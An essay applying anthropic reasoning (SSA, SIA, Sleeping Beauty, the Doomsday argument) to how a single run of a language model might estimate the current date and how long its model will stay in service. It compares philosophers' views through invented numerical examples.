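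| Unit (all numbers invented) | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Token, if fourth-quarter runs are four times as long | 6.25% | 18.75% | 25% | 50% |
| Task, if fourth-quarter tasks take two runs each | 11.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Day of service | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Most of these units do not fit the question, though. Elga's principle counts things that could be in the same state as the present run, with this context as their only evidence. The weights have no single context. The collective has thousands of contexts across its members, but no member has access to another's. A persona or a lineage may include models with different weights, which are not in the same state even when they receive the same text.

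A scaffolded system is a stronger alternative, since its memory can connect several runs. But a run can use that memory only as text in its context, and without such text it has to answer without help from the other runs. The conversation is therefore the best of the six units for the question of the date. More exactly, the unit is each occasion on which the model continues this context. *The Artificial Self* notes that users can roll a conversation back and try again, and each new attempt is a separate occasion. This doesn't settle what a model is in general, or what it should care about preserving.

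Elga's treatment of Al and his duplicate supports counting simultaneous runs separately. The two wake on the same morning, and Elga counts them separately because they are different individuals. Similarly, two servers that process "Hello" in the same second reply to two different users, who may go on to write different things. Someone could still regard the servers' identical calculations as one calculation done twice, with no second point of view. If all simultaneous runs counted as one, a busy model would have roughly one run at every moment, and its belief would again be spread evenly over calendar time.

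Elga is not entirely comfortable with the consequences of this reasoning. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, all in his own state and all facing torture if they surrendered. His enemies could have responded with thousands, and he with millions. In the four-quarter example, suppose someone sends "Hello" another 9,000 times on a single afternoon in the fourth quarter. That quarter's share of the runs rises from 20 to 92 per cent. Even a first-quarter run that was somehow given the whole history would have to assign a probability of 92 per cent to the fourth quarter. This is odd, but 92 per cent of the runs that reasoned this way would be in the fourth quarter.

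### Whether reason requires equal credence

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's derivation is circular. Suppose Al wakes in the second case 90 per cent confident that he is Al. If he then learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, Bayes' theorem raises his credence in heads from 10 to 50 per cent:

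$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=0.5.$$

This is consistent. Al's credence in heads stays at 10 per cent only if he started with equal credence in being Al and being the duplicate, and that equality is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and his co-authors also dispute the claim that Al has neither gained nor lost relevant information in the coma case. He is no longer sure who he is, and he now knows that his identity matches the coin's result.

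Elga also supported his third claim by arguing that someone would have woken in this state either way, but that will not persuade anyone who thinks Al should favour being Al. Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility. That default applies to the run that might be in March or September, because its weights and text are the same in both months, so nothing favours either month.

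Cosmology illustrates a problem with abandoning the default. If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations may produce many copies of us. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, argues that the standard explanation of why disorder increases with time then needs an extra assumption, that we live early in the universe's history, before it first reaches equilibrium. But a rival theory, on which our surroundings are themselves a fluctuation, can be combined with an equally convenient assumption about where we are, and the evidence cannot decide between the two theories. Similarly, a run that favours early dates without a reason is no better justified than one that favours late dates.

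Weatherson rejects equal credence even as a default. He follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. We face uncertainty about whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century, because we have no good reason to choose any precise probability. Weatherson thinks that Al's identity and O'Leary's time are uncertain in this sense, and that Elga's principle turns ignorance into a guide to action.

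Instead, he represents a person's opinions by a set of probability functions, so a credence can be a range. If there are just two runs, treating them alike only requires giving both the same range, which could be 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1. He therefore also rejects Elga's claim about the coma case. On waking, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence about the coin becomes as imprecise as his credence about who he is.

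Two of Weatherson's other objections matter less for runs. In one, a thousand rooms change from green to red so gradually that neighbouring rooms look identical. Taken literally, Elga's principle would require equal credence in being in each room. Contexts avoid this problem because two texts either match exactly or do not. In the other, there are infinitely many duplicates. Equal credence in being each one would have to be zero, yet the credence that you are one of them is 1. A known history of use contains a finite number of runs, so their shares can add up to 1.

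His main objection does apply to runs. But if a run's credence in being any particular one of the 1,000 runs ranges from 0 to 1, its credence in being in the third quarter can too. It then can't conclude that the third quarter is more likely than the first, even though it knows that four times as many runs take place in the third. Its ignorance differs from ours about a nuclear attack, because it knows exactly how the runs it might be are divided among the quarters. It also differs from the roulette player's, because a wheel selects the slot, while nothing selects which run a run is.

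This missing selection is central to *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024). Someone who wakes without an alarm may wonder what time it is. In each possible world she wakes at only one time that morning, and biological processes determine when, so her credences can reflect what she knows about those processes. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidates belong to the same possible world, as Dr. Evil and his duplicate do. No process determines which of the two someone is, and Adlam argues that rationality then requires only that the credences obey the laws of probability.

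On her view, such credences record what a person cares about. She imagines researchers replacing her with five copies in comas, who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and get food in proportion to their number for a year. When they wake, each bets on her own number without knowing how heavy she is. To win as many bets as possible, all five should bet on 1. If winnings matter in proportion to the winner's weight, and the copy with number 10 is more than twice as heavy as each copy with number 1, all five should bet on 10. In general, if a copy's winnings have importance $c_i$, the credences that serve this goal are

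$$p_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Choosing the goal therefore fixes the credences, and no experiment could show that they are wrong. Adlam applies this to different times in one person's life as well as to different people. In the invented example, 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent are the right credences for someone who cares equally about every conversation, while the token figures suit someone who cares equally about every token. In the short essay *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), Adlam says that a bettor might reasonably ignore a duplicate who will die soon after the experiment. Likewise, someone might ignore the 9,000 extra runs if nobody reads the replies.

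Adlam's position is hard to accept when the numbers are very unequal. If all 1,000 runs take place in the third quarter, a run that knows this can be certain of the quarter. If one of them takes place in the first quarter instead, her view implies that a run may rationally be confident that it is that one. She accepts a similar sudden change in an example about simulated people, arguing that certainty there is a judgement about which situations are compatible with one's experience, not simply the limit of high credence. Her view is consistent, but it means that a run has no reason to expect to be in the third quarter even when it knows that 999 of the 1,000 runs are.

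A known record of runs does not escape Adlam's objection if it is a complete log with many identical entries, because the remaining uncertainty is purely self-locating. But if the run knows only the quarterly totals and its context occurs just once, such as a long account of one family's broken boiler, then whether that conversation takes place in the third quarter is an ordinary question about the world. An outsider with the same totals could also answer 40 per cent, if people are equally likely to write such a text in any quarter. A process also determines the answer, since the boiler failed on a particular day and somebody wrote to the model about it. Adlam considers Bostrom's example of a driver who reasons as a random sample of everyone on the motorway only superficially self-locating, because a causal history put the driver there. Long conversations are rarely identical, so the rule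 usually has this ordinary support. For a bare "Hello", it is supported only by the default of equal credence or by a decision to treat every conversation as equally important.

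## When it is unknown how long and how widely a model will be used

When a developer releases a model, the developer does not know when it will retire the model or how many people will use it. A run of the model lacks this information too. Given one possible history of use, the run can still divide its credence among dates in proportion to the number of runs on each. But it also needs a credence in each history, and some histories contain many more runs than others. This raises the question of whether the extra runs count as evidence for the history that contains them. The Sleeping Beauty problem is a small version of this one, because Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails and once if it lands heads.

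### The arguments for one third and one half

Beauty's three possibilities are $H_1$ (Heads and Monday), $T_1$ (Tails and Monday) and $T_2$ (Tails and Tuesday). Elga argues in two steps that she should give each a credence of one third.

The first step compares the two Tails possibilities. Halfers and thirders generally agree that if Beauty learns that the coin landed Tails, she should give the two days equal credence. Learning Tails does not change the ratio of her credences in the two possibilities, so $P(T_1)=P(T_2)$ before she learns it too.

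The second step compares the two Monday possibilities. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday whatever the coin does, so they could toss it after that waking, and the timing should not affect her credence in Heads. Suppose they toss it on Monday night, and Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence in Heads is now her credence that a future toss of a fair coin will land Heads, which should be one half. So $P(H_1)=P(T_1)$. All three credences are equal and sum to 1, so her credence in Heads before she learns that it is Monday should be one third.

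David Lewis's reply of 2001, which Bostrom (2006) sets out in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, begins on Sunday. Beauty's credence in Heads is one half when she falls asleep. She already knows that she will wake, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, and her credence should stay at one half. The two Tails possibilities share the other half equally, so each gets one quarter. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads rises:

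$$P(H_1\mid H_1\text{ or }T_1)=\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/4}=\frac23.$$

Once Sleeping Beauty learns that it is Monday, she is two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land Heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis accepts this. He thinks that learning the day gives her evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it.

Lewis says Beauty's credence in Heads should be one half before she learns that it is Monday, and Elga says it should be one half afterwards. It cannot be one half both times if she revises her beliefs in the usual way. Learning that it is Monday rules out a Tuesday waking, which happens only if the coin lands Tails, so it makes Heads more likely.

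Lewis's claim that waking changes nothing is open to doubt. Bostrom points out that if "I am not yet in the future" can be evidence about a coin, then so can "I am now inside the experiment", and Lewis gives no reason to count one but not the other. Nor can Lewis rely on conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a certainty can never weaken under that rule, but someone who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon has to give up that certainty as time passes. Philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs amending for beliefs of this kind. Beauty was certain on Sunday that it was Sunday but is no longer certain of this when she wakes, so her beliefs have changed even though she has ruled out no possible world.

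Elga uses this change to explain the drop to one third. On Sunday, Beauty's position in time was irrelevant to her credence in Heads. It becomes relevant when she wakes, because her credence in Heads is one half supposing it is Monday and zero supposing it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by how likely each day is, so it must be below one half.

His second step also has a weakness. It assumes that someone who knows the chance of a future coin toss should adopt that chance as her credence. The usual principle makes an exception for people with other relevant information, and Bostrom argues that knowing the day might be such information. Whether it is depends on which answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is right, so the principle cannot settle the dispute.

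### The two principles behind the answers

SSA and SIA, which agree when the history of use is known, extend these answers to any number of observers. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, applies SSA's random draw from a reference class to cases where the number of observers is itself uncertain. Let $R(w)$ be the number of members of your reference class in a possible world $w$, and let $N(w)$ be how many of them have exactly your evidence. If $P(w)$ is your credence in $w$ on ordinary grounds, SSA gives

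$$C_{\text{SSA}}(w)\propto P(w)\,\frac{N(w)}{R(w)}.$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "in proportion to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

SIA tells you to take your own existence as a reason to favour worlds with many observers. It first multiplies $P(w)$ by $R(w)$, then applies the same sampling rule:

$$C_{\text{SIA}}(w)\propto P(w)\,R(w)\,\frac{N(w)}{R(w)}=P(w)\,N(w).$$

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out the cancellation in the last line. The choice of reference class can matter a great deal under SSA, but it doesn't matter under SIA as long as the class includes everyone who might have your evidence.

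If the class contains only Beauty's wakings, $N$ and $R$ are both 1 for Heads and both 2 for Tails. SSA then gives Heads a probability of one half, as Lewis does, and SIA gives it one third, as Elga does.

### Twelve months or forty-eight

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 conversations a month that open with only "Hello". At the end of month 12, its developer will toss a fair coin to decide whether to retire the model or keep it in service for another 36 months with the same traffic. There are two possible histories, a short one with 12,000 "Hello" runs and a long one with 48,000. Each of these runs has information about the whole arrangement, but not about the date or the result of the toss. For now, its reference class is the model's own "Hello" runs.

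Under SSA, $N/R$ is 1 in both histories, so they stay at 50:50. The first year contains every run in the short history and a quarter of the runs in the long one:

$$C(\text{first year})=0.5\times 1+0.5\times\tfrac{12}{48}=0.625.$$

Each month of the first year after release gets a probability of $0.5/12+0.5/48$, or about 5.2 per cent, so the run's median estimate of the present date should be $0.5/0.0521=9.6$ months after release.

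Under SIA, the histories first get weights of $0.5\times 12{,}000$ and $0.5\times 48{,}000$, a ratio of 20:80. Then

$$C(\text{first year})=0.2\times 1+0.8\times\tfrac{12}{48}=0.4.$$

Reaching the median takes another 10 percentage points, and each later month adds $0.8/48$, or 1.67 per cent. That is six more months, so the median is 18 months after release. The medians under the two principles therefore differ by more than eight months.

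The same difference appears in general form if $n_d(w)$ is the number of matching runs on date $d$ in history $w$:

$$C_{\text{SSA}}(d)=\sum_w P(w)\frac{n_d(w)}{N(w)},\qquad C_{\text{SIA}}(d)=\frac{\sum_w P(w)\,n_d(w)}{\sum_w P(w)\,N(w)}.$$

Under SSA, a date's probability is its share of the runs within each history, averaged across the histories. Under SIA, it is the expected number of runs on that date divided by the expected total. In the example, the first twelve months are certain to happen and the next thirty-six have an even chance, so the two periods get weights of 12 and 18 under SIA, and the probability of being in the first is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent.

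Elga's two steps lead to the SIA figures here. The first step says that all 48 months of the long history should get equal credence. The second says that the two histories should get equal credence when the month is known to be any particular month of the first year, such as month 6, because the toss is still to come. There are therefore sixty equally likely combinations of history and month, twelve of them in the short history.

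Under SIA, how widely people use a model also matters. Suppose the long history has twice the monthly traffic from the start, perhaps because the developer keeps popular models for longer. SSA still gives odds of 50:50 and a median of 9.6 months, while SIA now gives odds of 11:89 and a median of 21 months.

Small chances of very long use affect SIA even more. Since people may go on using a model after its official retirement, a run might assign a credence of 1 per cent to the model staying in use at the original traffic for a century, and split the rest between 12 and 48 months. Under SSA, the median barely moves, to 9.7 months. Under SIA, it rises from 18 to 29.5 months, because the century of use contains so many runs that its credence rises from 1 to 29 per cent. Applying SIA therefore requires careful estimates of how probable unlikely histories are, and nobody has good data on how long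 people will go on running old models.

### Learning that it is month 6

Now suppose the run learns that it is in month 6. Under SSA, the chance of being a month-6 run is 1 in 12 if the history is short and 1 in 48 if it is long, so

$$\text{short}:\text{long}=0.5\times\tfrac1{12}\;:\;0.5\times\tfrac1{48}=80:20.$$

Under SIA, the run starts from 20:80, and the same evidence brings it back to even:

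$$\text{short}:\text{long}=0.2\times\tfrac1{12}\;:\;0.8\times\tfrac1{48}=50:50.$$

Bostrom's thought experiment Incubator gives a reason why a run should not stay at 50:50 both before and after it learns the month, even though the coin is fair. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. When the lights come on, a man who sees a white beard knows that the coin landed heads. Since seeing a white beard would raise his credence in heads, seeing a black beard must lower it. Similarly, a run that learned it was in month 20 would know that the history was long, so learning that it is in month 6 must make the long history less likely than before. SSA and SIA both satisfy this requirement, but they give the run different credences before it learns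 the month.

SIA gives even odds again only because the two histories contain the same number of month-6 runs. In the version with double traffic, SIA still gives 33:67 in favour of the long history after the model learns the month, while SSA gives 80:20 in favour of the short one, as before.

The SSA result is a small-scale version of the Doomsday argument about the human species, which John Leslie defends and credits to Brandon Carter. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you are a random sample from all humans, past and future, that position is a thousand times more probable with a total of 200 billion humans than with a total of 200 trillion. Someone who had thought the two totals equally likely should now be 99.9 per cent confident that the species will end after 200 billion.

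Some versions of the Doomsday argument rely on the idea that it would be strange to live at the beginning of history. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, answers with a parable in which a teacher reasons that it would be equally strange to live at the exact centre. About 109 billion people have been born so far, so the teacher infers that the number still to be born is probably not close to 109 billion, though it could easily be zero or many trillions. Lacki concludes that the Doomsday argument doesn't need any part of history to be special. A larger population makes every particular position less probable, and this alone produces the shift. In the invented model, any month from the first to the twelfth would have given 80:20.

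This forecast is hard to accept. The run puts the chance that the model will be retired at the end of the year at 80 per cent, while the developer, who also knows that it is month 6 and that the coin is fair, puts it at 50 per cent. The run has no evidence about the coin that the developer lacks. Bostrom describes a more extreme case in which researchers will toss a coin ten times and wake Beauty on a million further days unless all ten tosses land heads. By Lewis's reasoning, once Beauty knows that it is Monday, she should be more than 99 per cent confident of ten heads, which normally has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

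Defenders of the Doomsday argument can reply that it only shifts a starting estimate. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that someone who applied it to the minutes of their own life would expect to die before they finished reading the objection. Bostrom answers that the chance of dying within half an hour starts so small that even a large increase leaves it small. If the developer retired only one model in a hundred at twelve months, learning that it was month 6 would raise the run's credence in early retirement from 1 to about 4 per cent. This makes the conclusion less alarming, but the run's estimate is still about four times the developer's, even though the run has no more information.

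### Convinced by its own existence

SIA avoids the Doomsday shift but has a problem of its own. Bostrom imagines that physicists in 2100 have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother. Under SIA, the philosopher is right, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

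Suppose the prior odds are even that a run's model is a niche product with a thousand runs a day or a mass product with a billion. SIA makes the mass product a million times more likely before there is any evidence of its popularity. If the prior probability of the mass product were one in a thousand, SIA would still make it about a thousand times more likely than the niche product.

Bostrom thinks SIA gets the sampling wrong. SIA would be correct if a messenger had picked one observer from all those who could exist and then reported that this one did, but nobody could learn that they did not exist. He thinks you should instead treat yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, in which case your existence is not a coincidence that a larger population would help to explain. Lacki objects that SIA does not describe how anyone thinks, because we do not start out extremely confident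 that humanity will fill the galaxy and then become undecided when we notice that the year is 2021.

Lacki considers the Doomsday argument presumptuous in the same way, since it too reaches extreme confidence about distant times and places without observing them. For some theories, it multiplies the odds by more than $10^{40}$. Any data supporting the theory it disfavours would then be more likely to be a hoax than genuine.

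For the 12- and 48-month histories, both principles multiply the odds by only four. A retirement notice from the developer would easily outweigh that. But traffic can differ much more than length of service, and if it differed by a factor of a million, changing the run's conclusion would take as much evidence as changing the philosopher's.

### Keeping even odds throughout

Bostrom rejects both the answer of one third and Lewis's version of one half, and proposes a hybrid. In his view, Beauty's credence in Heads is one half before she learns the day, as Lewis says, and stays one half after she learns that it is Monday, as Elga says.

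To reconcile this with the usual rules of probability, he divides Beauty's life into brief stages. Learning that it is Monday moves her from a stage at which she doesn't know the day to one at which she does. At the earlier stage, the probability of Heads given that it is Monday can therefore be two thirds without determining what she should believe at the later stage. There she starts afresh and considers only stages at which she knows it is Monday. There is one such stage whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she gives Heads a probability of one half.

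| Invented model with 12 or 48 months of service | SSA | SIA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, date unknown | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| First year, date unknown | 62.5% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Median time since release, date unknown | 9.6 months | 18 months | 9.6 months |
| Short history, after learning that it is month 6 | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The hybrid avoids both the early-retirement forecast and the belief in heavy use, but it allows a run to foresee that learning the month will, on average, lower its credence in the short history. While it doesn't know the date, the run gives the short history 50 per cent and is 62.5 per cent confident that it is in the first year. Once it learns the month, it will give the short history 50 per cent if the month falls in the first year and zero otherwise, for an average of 31.25 per cent. A run that already expects this drop seems to have a reason to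 lower its credence now. Bostrom's own point about the white beard also counts against the hybrid, unless learning the date really turns the run into a new stage with a new comparison group. Such a change is hard to accept when a run reads the date halfway through a conversation and still has all the earlier text in its context.

The hybrid gives different results when an experiment happens many times. If Beauty goes through it twice, with a separate toss each time, and can't tell which round she is in, Bostrom calculates a credence of $5/12$ that the coin for the current round landed Heads. With thousands of rounds, it approaches one third, because about a third of all the actual wakings will then be Heads wakings. Applied to two models with the invented histories, a separate coin for each and no way to tell which model a run belongs to, the hybrid gives the short history

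$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{12}{60}+\tfrac14\times 0=0.35.$$

With many such models, the figure falls to 20 per cent, the same as under SIA. The total number of runs no longer depends much on luck, since about half the models will last 12 months and half 48. A run is more likely to belong to a long-lived model because those models have more runs.

### Which runs belong in the reference class

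So far the reference class has contained only the "Hello" runs of one model. SSA gives different answers if the class also includes other models or people.

A change to Incubator shows why. Suppose that on heads the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a man with a white beard. You see that your beard is black, so you know you are in the first room. Bostrom says that your credence in heads should now be one half, whereas it was one third when the second room would have held a man. Even though you know which room you are in, your credence still depends on whether the thing in the other room would have belonged to your reference class. The rock does not belong, because it can't make a bet or be wrong about which room it is in.

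A run can be wrong about the date and can state odds, so it differs from the rock whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom leaves other cases open, including superintelligent computers, people who don't know the experimental set-up, and people who never happen to think about the question. Most runs would fall into the last group, since a model writing a recipe has no reason to consider the date. *Antropocentric Bias* makes it less important to decide what counts as an observer. In Leslie's example, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand people receive them in a later one. Anyone who has an emerald but doesn't know the century should bet on the later one. The paper replaces the people with two groups of green balls, and somebody who holds a ball of unknown origin should still think it came from the larger group. This works only if the process that delivered the ball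 did not favour the smaller group, so the question becomes how the ball was selected rather than what counts as an observer.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the run knows which model it belongs to, and that other members of its reference class amount to $K$ months' worth of this model's traffic in either history. SSA then gives

$$\text{date unknown:}\quad \text{short}:\text{long}=\frac{12}{K+12}:\frac{48}{K+48},$$

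$$\text{month 6:}\quad \text{short}:\text{long}=\frac{1}{K+12}:\frac{1}{K+48}.$$

| Reference class (all numbers invented) | Short history, date unknown | Median time since release | Short history, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model's runs ($K=0$) | 50% | 9.6 months | 80% |
| Also a few other models ($K=24$) | 33.3% | 12 months | 66.7% |
| Also many other models ($K=1{,}188$) | 20.5% | 17.8 months | 50.7% |
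| All thinkers, including people ($K$ far larger) | about 20% | about 18 months | about 50% |

As the reference class grows, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) approaches the self-indication assumption (SIA). In a wide class, being a run of this model is unlikely, but less unlikely if the model has many runs. Being one of its runs is therefore evidence for the long history, which cancels the evidence for the short history from learning that it is month 6.

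Bostrom calls the general point the no-outsider requirement. Anyone who applies SSA has to include every being that belongs in the reference class, because leaving some out can give the wrong answer. Suppose humans know of a million alien civilisations that will each contain 200 billion people and a million that will each contain 200 trillion. Most people live in the large civilisations, so before you consider your birth rank you should expect humanity to be one of them. Your early birth rank exactly cancels that expectation, leaving the ordinary estimate of humanity's prospects. Bostrom treats individual lifespans the same way, since we know roughly how long other people live.

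A run may know how long other models stay in use, because developers announce retirement dates. If other models belong in its reference class, it has no reason to expect early retirement just because its own model is young. If it knew nothing about how long models usually last, an early date would still be evidence, under SSA, that models in general are short-lived.

A narrower class makes the Doomsday shift stronger. If a run in month 6 counted only this model's runs from month 6 onward, it would be in the first of 7 months or the first of 43, and the short history would get a probability of 86 per cent. Leslie thought that people could choose the class to suit their question and adjust their starting estimate to correct for the choice. Bostrom replies that the starting estimate comes from ordinary evidence, so it stays the same when the class changes. A human who asks when humanity will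 end would then get one answer using the class of all humans and an incompatible one using the class of humans who know who discovered the structure of DNA. Bostrom rules out classes that include rocks or leave out everyone born before you, but accepts that much of the choice is subjective, which critics of SSA regard as a serious flaw. Neal allows that people may start from different beliefs about the world, but says that a choice of reference class is not such a belief. If it reflects anything, he says, it reflects an ethical judgement, which should not affect what we think the facts are.

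The widest reference class also has a drawback. Lacki argues that if it includes every conscious being, SSA counts against any theory on which other beings are numerous, and ultimately favours the belief that one is alone in the world. A run that included all thinkers in its class would reasonably estimate when its own model will be retired, but it would also seem to have proof that the universe contains hardly anyone else.

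### Where the runs share an ordinary world

The philosopher in Bostrom's story compares whole universes, with no one outside them to consult. A model, by contrast, runs in a world that also contains people and other software, most of which will remain after the model is retired. Neal tests principles of this kind by adding hypothetical companion observers to the puzzles, and argues that doing so supports a credence of one third in heads for Sleeping Beauty.

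Suppose a monitoring program operates for all 48 months, even if the model is withdrawn earlier, and at some point, without knowing the date, it checks whether the model is in service. The check will succeed with probability $12/48$ if the history is short and with certainty if it is long. If it succeeds, the program should move from 50:50 to 20:80 for short against long, and if it then learns that it is month 6, it should return to 50:50. This is ordinary updating on evidence, and it gives the same odds as SIA. Now let the program exchange messages with the run it has found, so that the two share everything they know. A run that follows SSA with the narrow class will still assign 50:50 before learning the month and 80:20 afterwards. There is a real difference between them, since the program might have found the model switched off, whereas the run could never have found itself not running.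 But it is hard to see why this should make them assign different odds to a coin toss once they have pooled their evidence.

SSA's figures are right for a different observer. Suppose an engineer waits until the model has been retired, then draws one conversation at random from the complete archive without checking the archive's size. If the conversation comes from month 6, she should give the short history a probability of 80 per cent. Lacki likewise holds that a Doomsday argument can work for an outsider who samples from a population, but fails for a member who applies it to itself. He proposes that facts about where or when one is do not bear directly on theories of the physical world.

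Many runs begin more like the monitoring program's check than the engineer's draw. At some moment in those four years, a user types a question into an app, which passes it to whatever model is then in service. The user and the question would have existed even if the developer had already retired this model. Neal gives a similar example. You take part in an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, and at first you consider every number from 1 to 20 equally likely. If the researchers recruited from a fixed pool, they were 20 times as likely to recruit you for a study with 20 subjects as for a study with one. After you are recruited, your probability for a study of 20 should therefore rise from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, and your probability for a study of one should fall to about 0.5 per cent, so it is not presumptuous to conclude that the study is probably large.

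By the same reasoning, a run may conclude that its model is probably popular if its conversations would otherwise have gone to other models. SSA gives the same result when the reference class covers all models and successors take over the traffic of retired ones. The total number of runs is then the same in both histories, so the probability of the short history is exactly 20 per cent when the date is unknown and 50 per cent when it is known to be month 6.

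The agreement ends when one history contains conversations that would not otherwise have taken place. A cheap and capable model may lead programmers to start millions of automated tasks that no one would have given to an older model. Neal makes a similar distinction between two versions of the Presumptuous Philosopher. If the theories differ about how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size, he thinks SIA's answer is correct. If they differ about the size of the universe, he thinks the case supports no clear conclusion. In his own method, full non-indexical conditioning, a person's evidence is that someone with all their memories exists. This method usually agrees with SIA.

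In the version of the invented model where the long history has twice the traffic, suppose all the extra conversations are ones that would not otherwise have happened. The conversations that would have happened anyway are enough to support odds of 20:80 and a median of 18 months after release. Moving the median to 21 months requires treating the existence of the extra conversations as evidence in itself.

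## Carrying belief from training into a conversation, and learning from what it contains

A language model starts a conversation with what it learned in training, including facts about the world, perhaps some idea of how long people use language models, and a tendency to treat the cutoff year as the present. The context can then add anything from a single word to a folder of recent documents. Combining the two is difficult because some of what was true when people wrote the training text is no longer true when someone uses the model.

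### Beliefs that go out of date

Conditionalization sets the new credence in a claim $x$ equal to the old credence in $x$ given the new evidence $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)=P_{\text{old}}(x\mid E).$$

Conditionalization never weakens a certainty, so it suits a claim such as "the 2022 World Cup took place in Qatar" but not "it is now 2024", which was true when someone wrote a training document and is false when a user sends a message in 2026. A reasoner who had been certain that it was 2024 could not apply the rule on seeing a newspaper from 2026, because that would mean dividing by a credence of zero.

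Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, gives the example of Olga, who wakes and sees her clock blinking 6 a.m. The blinking means that the clock reset during the night, but she is certain that it is at most a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock is blinking 2 p.m. Conditionalization can't tell her how confident to be that it is now afternoon, because when she first woke she was certain that "the clock now reads 2 p.m." was false.

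Titelbaum replaces it with two principles. Olga may condition only if everything she was certain of before is still certain. And she may add or remove claims containing "now" without disturbing her other credences, provided that at each moment she can translate them into claims without it. At her first waking, "now" means "the first time I wake", and at her second it means "the second time I wake". The translated claims never go out of date, so she can condition on them and then translate back:

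$$P_2(\text{afternoon now})=P_1(\text{afternoon at 2nd waking}\mid\text{clock reads 2 p.m. at 2nd waking}).$$

A run whose context gives the date can do the same. Suppose the invented model, which has equal chances of staying in service for 12 or 48 months, reads in its system prompt that it is month 6. "Now" then translates as "month 6". The model was going to be in use in that month either way, so its credence in the short history stays at 50 per cent. The same applies to what the model learned about time. It can carry "my training data ends in December 2023" from training into use unchanged, but not "it is 2023".

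In an undated run, a model cannot translate "now" into a specific date, and Beauty has the same problem on Monday morning. Titelbaum avoids it by first comparing Sunday with Monday night, after someone has told her the day. She has a name for the day at both times, so her credence in Heads should be the same. Between Monday morning and Monday night she loses no certainties, so ordinary conditioning applies, and learning that it is Monday raises her credence in Heads. Her credence must therefore have been lower on Monday morning than on Sunday.

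Titelbaum therefore sides with Elga, but without Elga's assumption about the chances of future tosses. His conclusion also conflicts with Bostrom's hybrid, in which Beauty's credence is one half both before and after she learns the day. The hybrid requires her to learn both that it is Monday and that someone has now told her so. Titelbaum replies that she was always certain someone would tell her the day, so the extra information is only that some time has passed. For the invented model, his argument implies that an undated run's credence in the short history should be below 50 per cent. To get exactly 20 per cent, we must also assume that the run spreads its credence evenly over the months within each history.

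### Reasoning without a clock

Computer programs often have to act without knowing the time. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2004) analyzes Beauty's problem using a framework that he and Mark Tuttle had developed to describe knowledge in such systems. An agent's local state is all the information it has access to at a given moment. A run is a complete course of events from beginning to end, so it corresponds to a language model's history of use, not to a single conversation. An agent always knows the time if no local state can occur at two different times. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because the same local state, consisting of its frozen weights and the word "Hello", may occur in month 3 and again in month 30.

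Halpern argues that Beauty's trouble comes from lacking a clock and that the drug is incidental. Someone who forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing can face the same three possibilities as Beauty. She knows that a coin has landed, and that she will hear the experiment is over after one round if it landed heads and after two if it landed tails. Her position is closer to that of a run, which has lost no memories either.

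An agent without a clock has at least two reasonable ways to turn the probabilities of histories into probabilities of moments. Halpern and Tuttle's rule divides each history's probability among the moments in it that match the agent's state. The rule that Halpern attributes to Elga gives every matching moment the full probability of its history, then scales the results so they sum to 1. Beauty's probability of heads is one half under the first rule and one third under the second, and the odds between the model's short and long histories are 50:50 under the first and 20:80 under the second. The two rules agree only if every possible history contains the same number of matching moments.

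Halpern thinks the dividing rule has an advantage because, under it, an agent who forgets nothing always revises her credences about histories by conditioning. Under the counting rule, Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will drop from one half to one third whatever happens. That violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which someone who will reach a particular credence no matter what she learns should hold it already. The counting rule looks stranger still with a coin that has a 99 per cent chance of heads. If Beauty wakes once after heads and 9,900 times after tails, she falls asleep 99 per cent confident of heads and wakes 99 per cent confident of tails.

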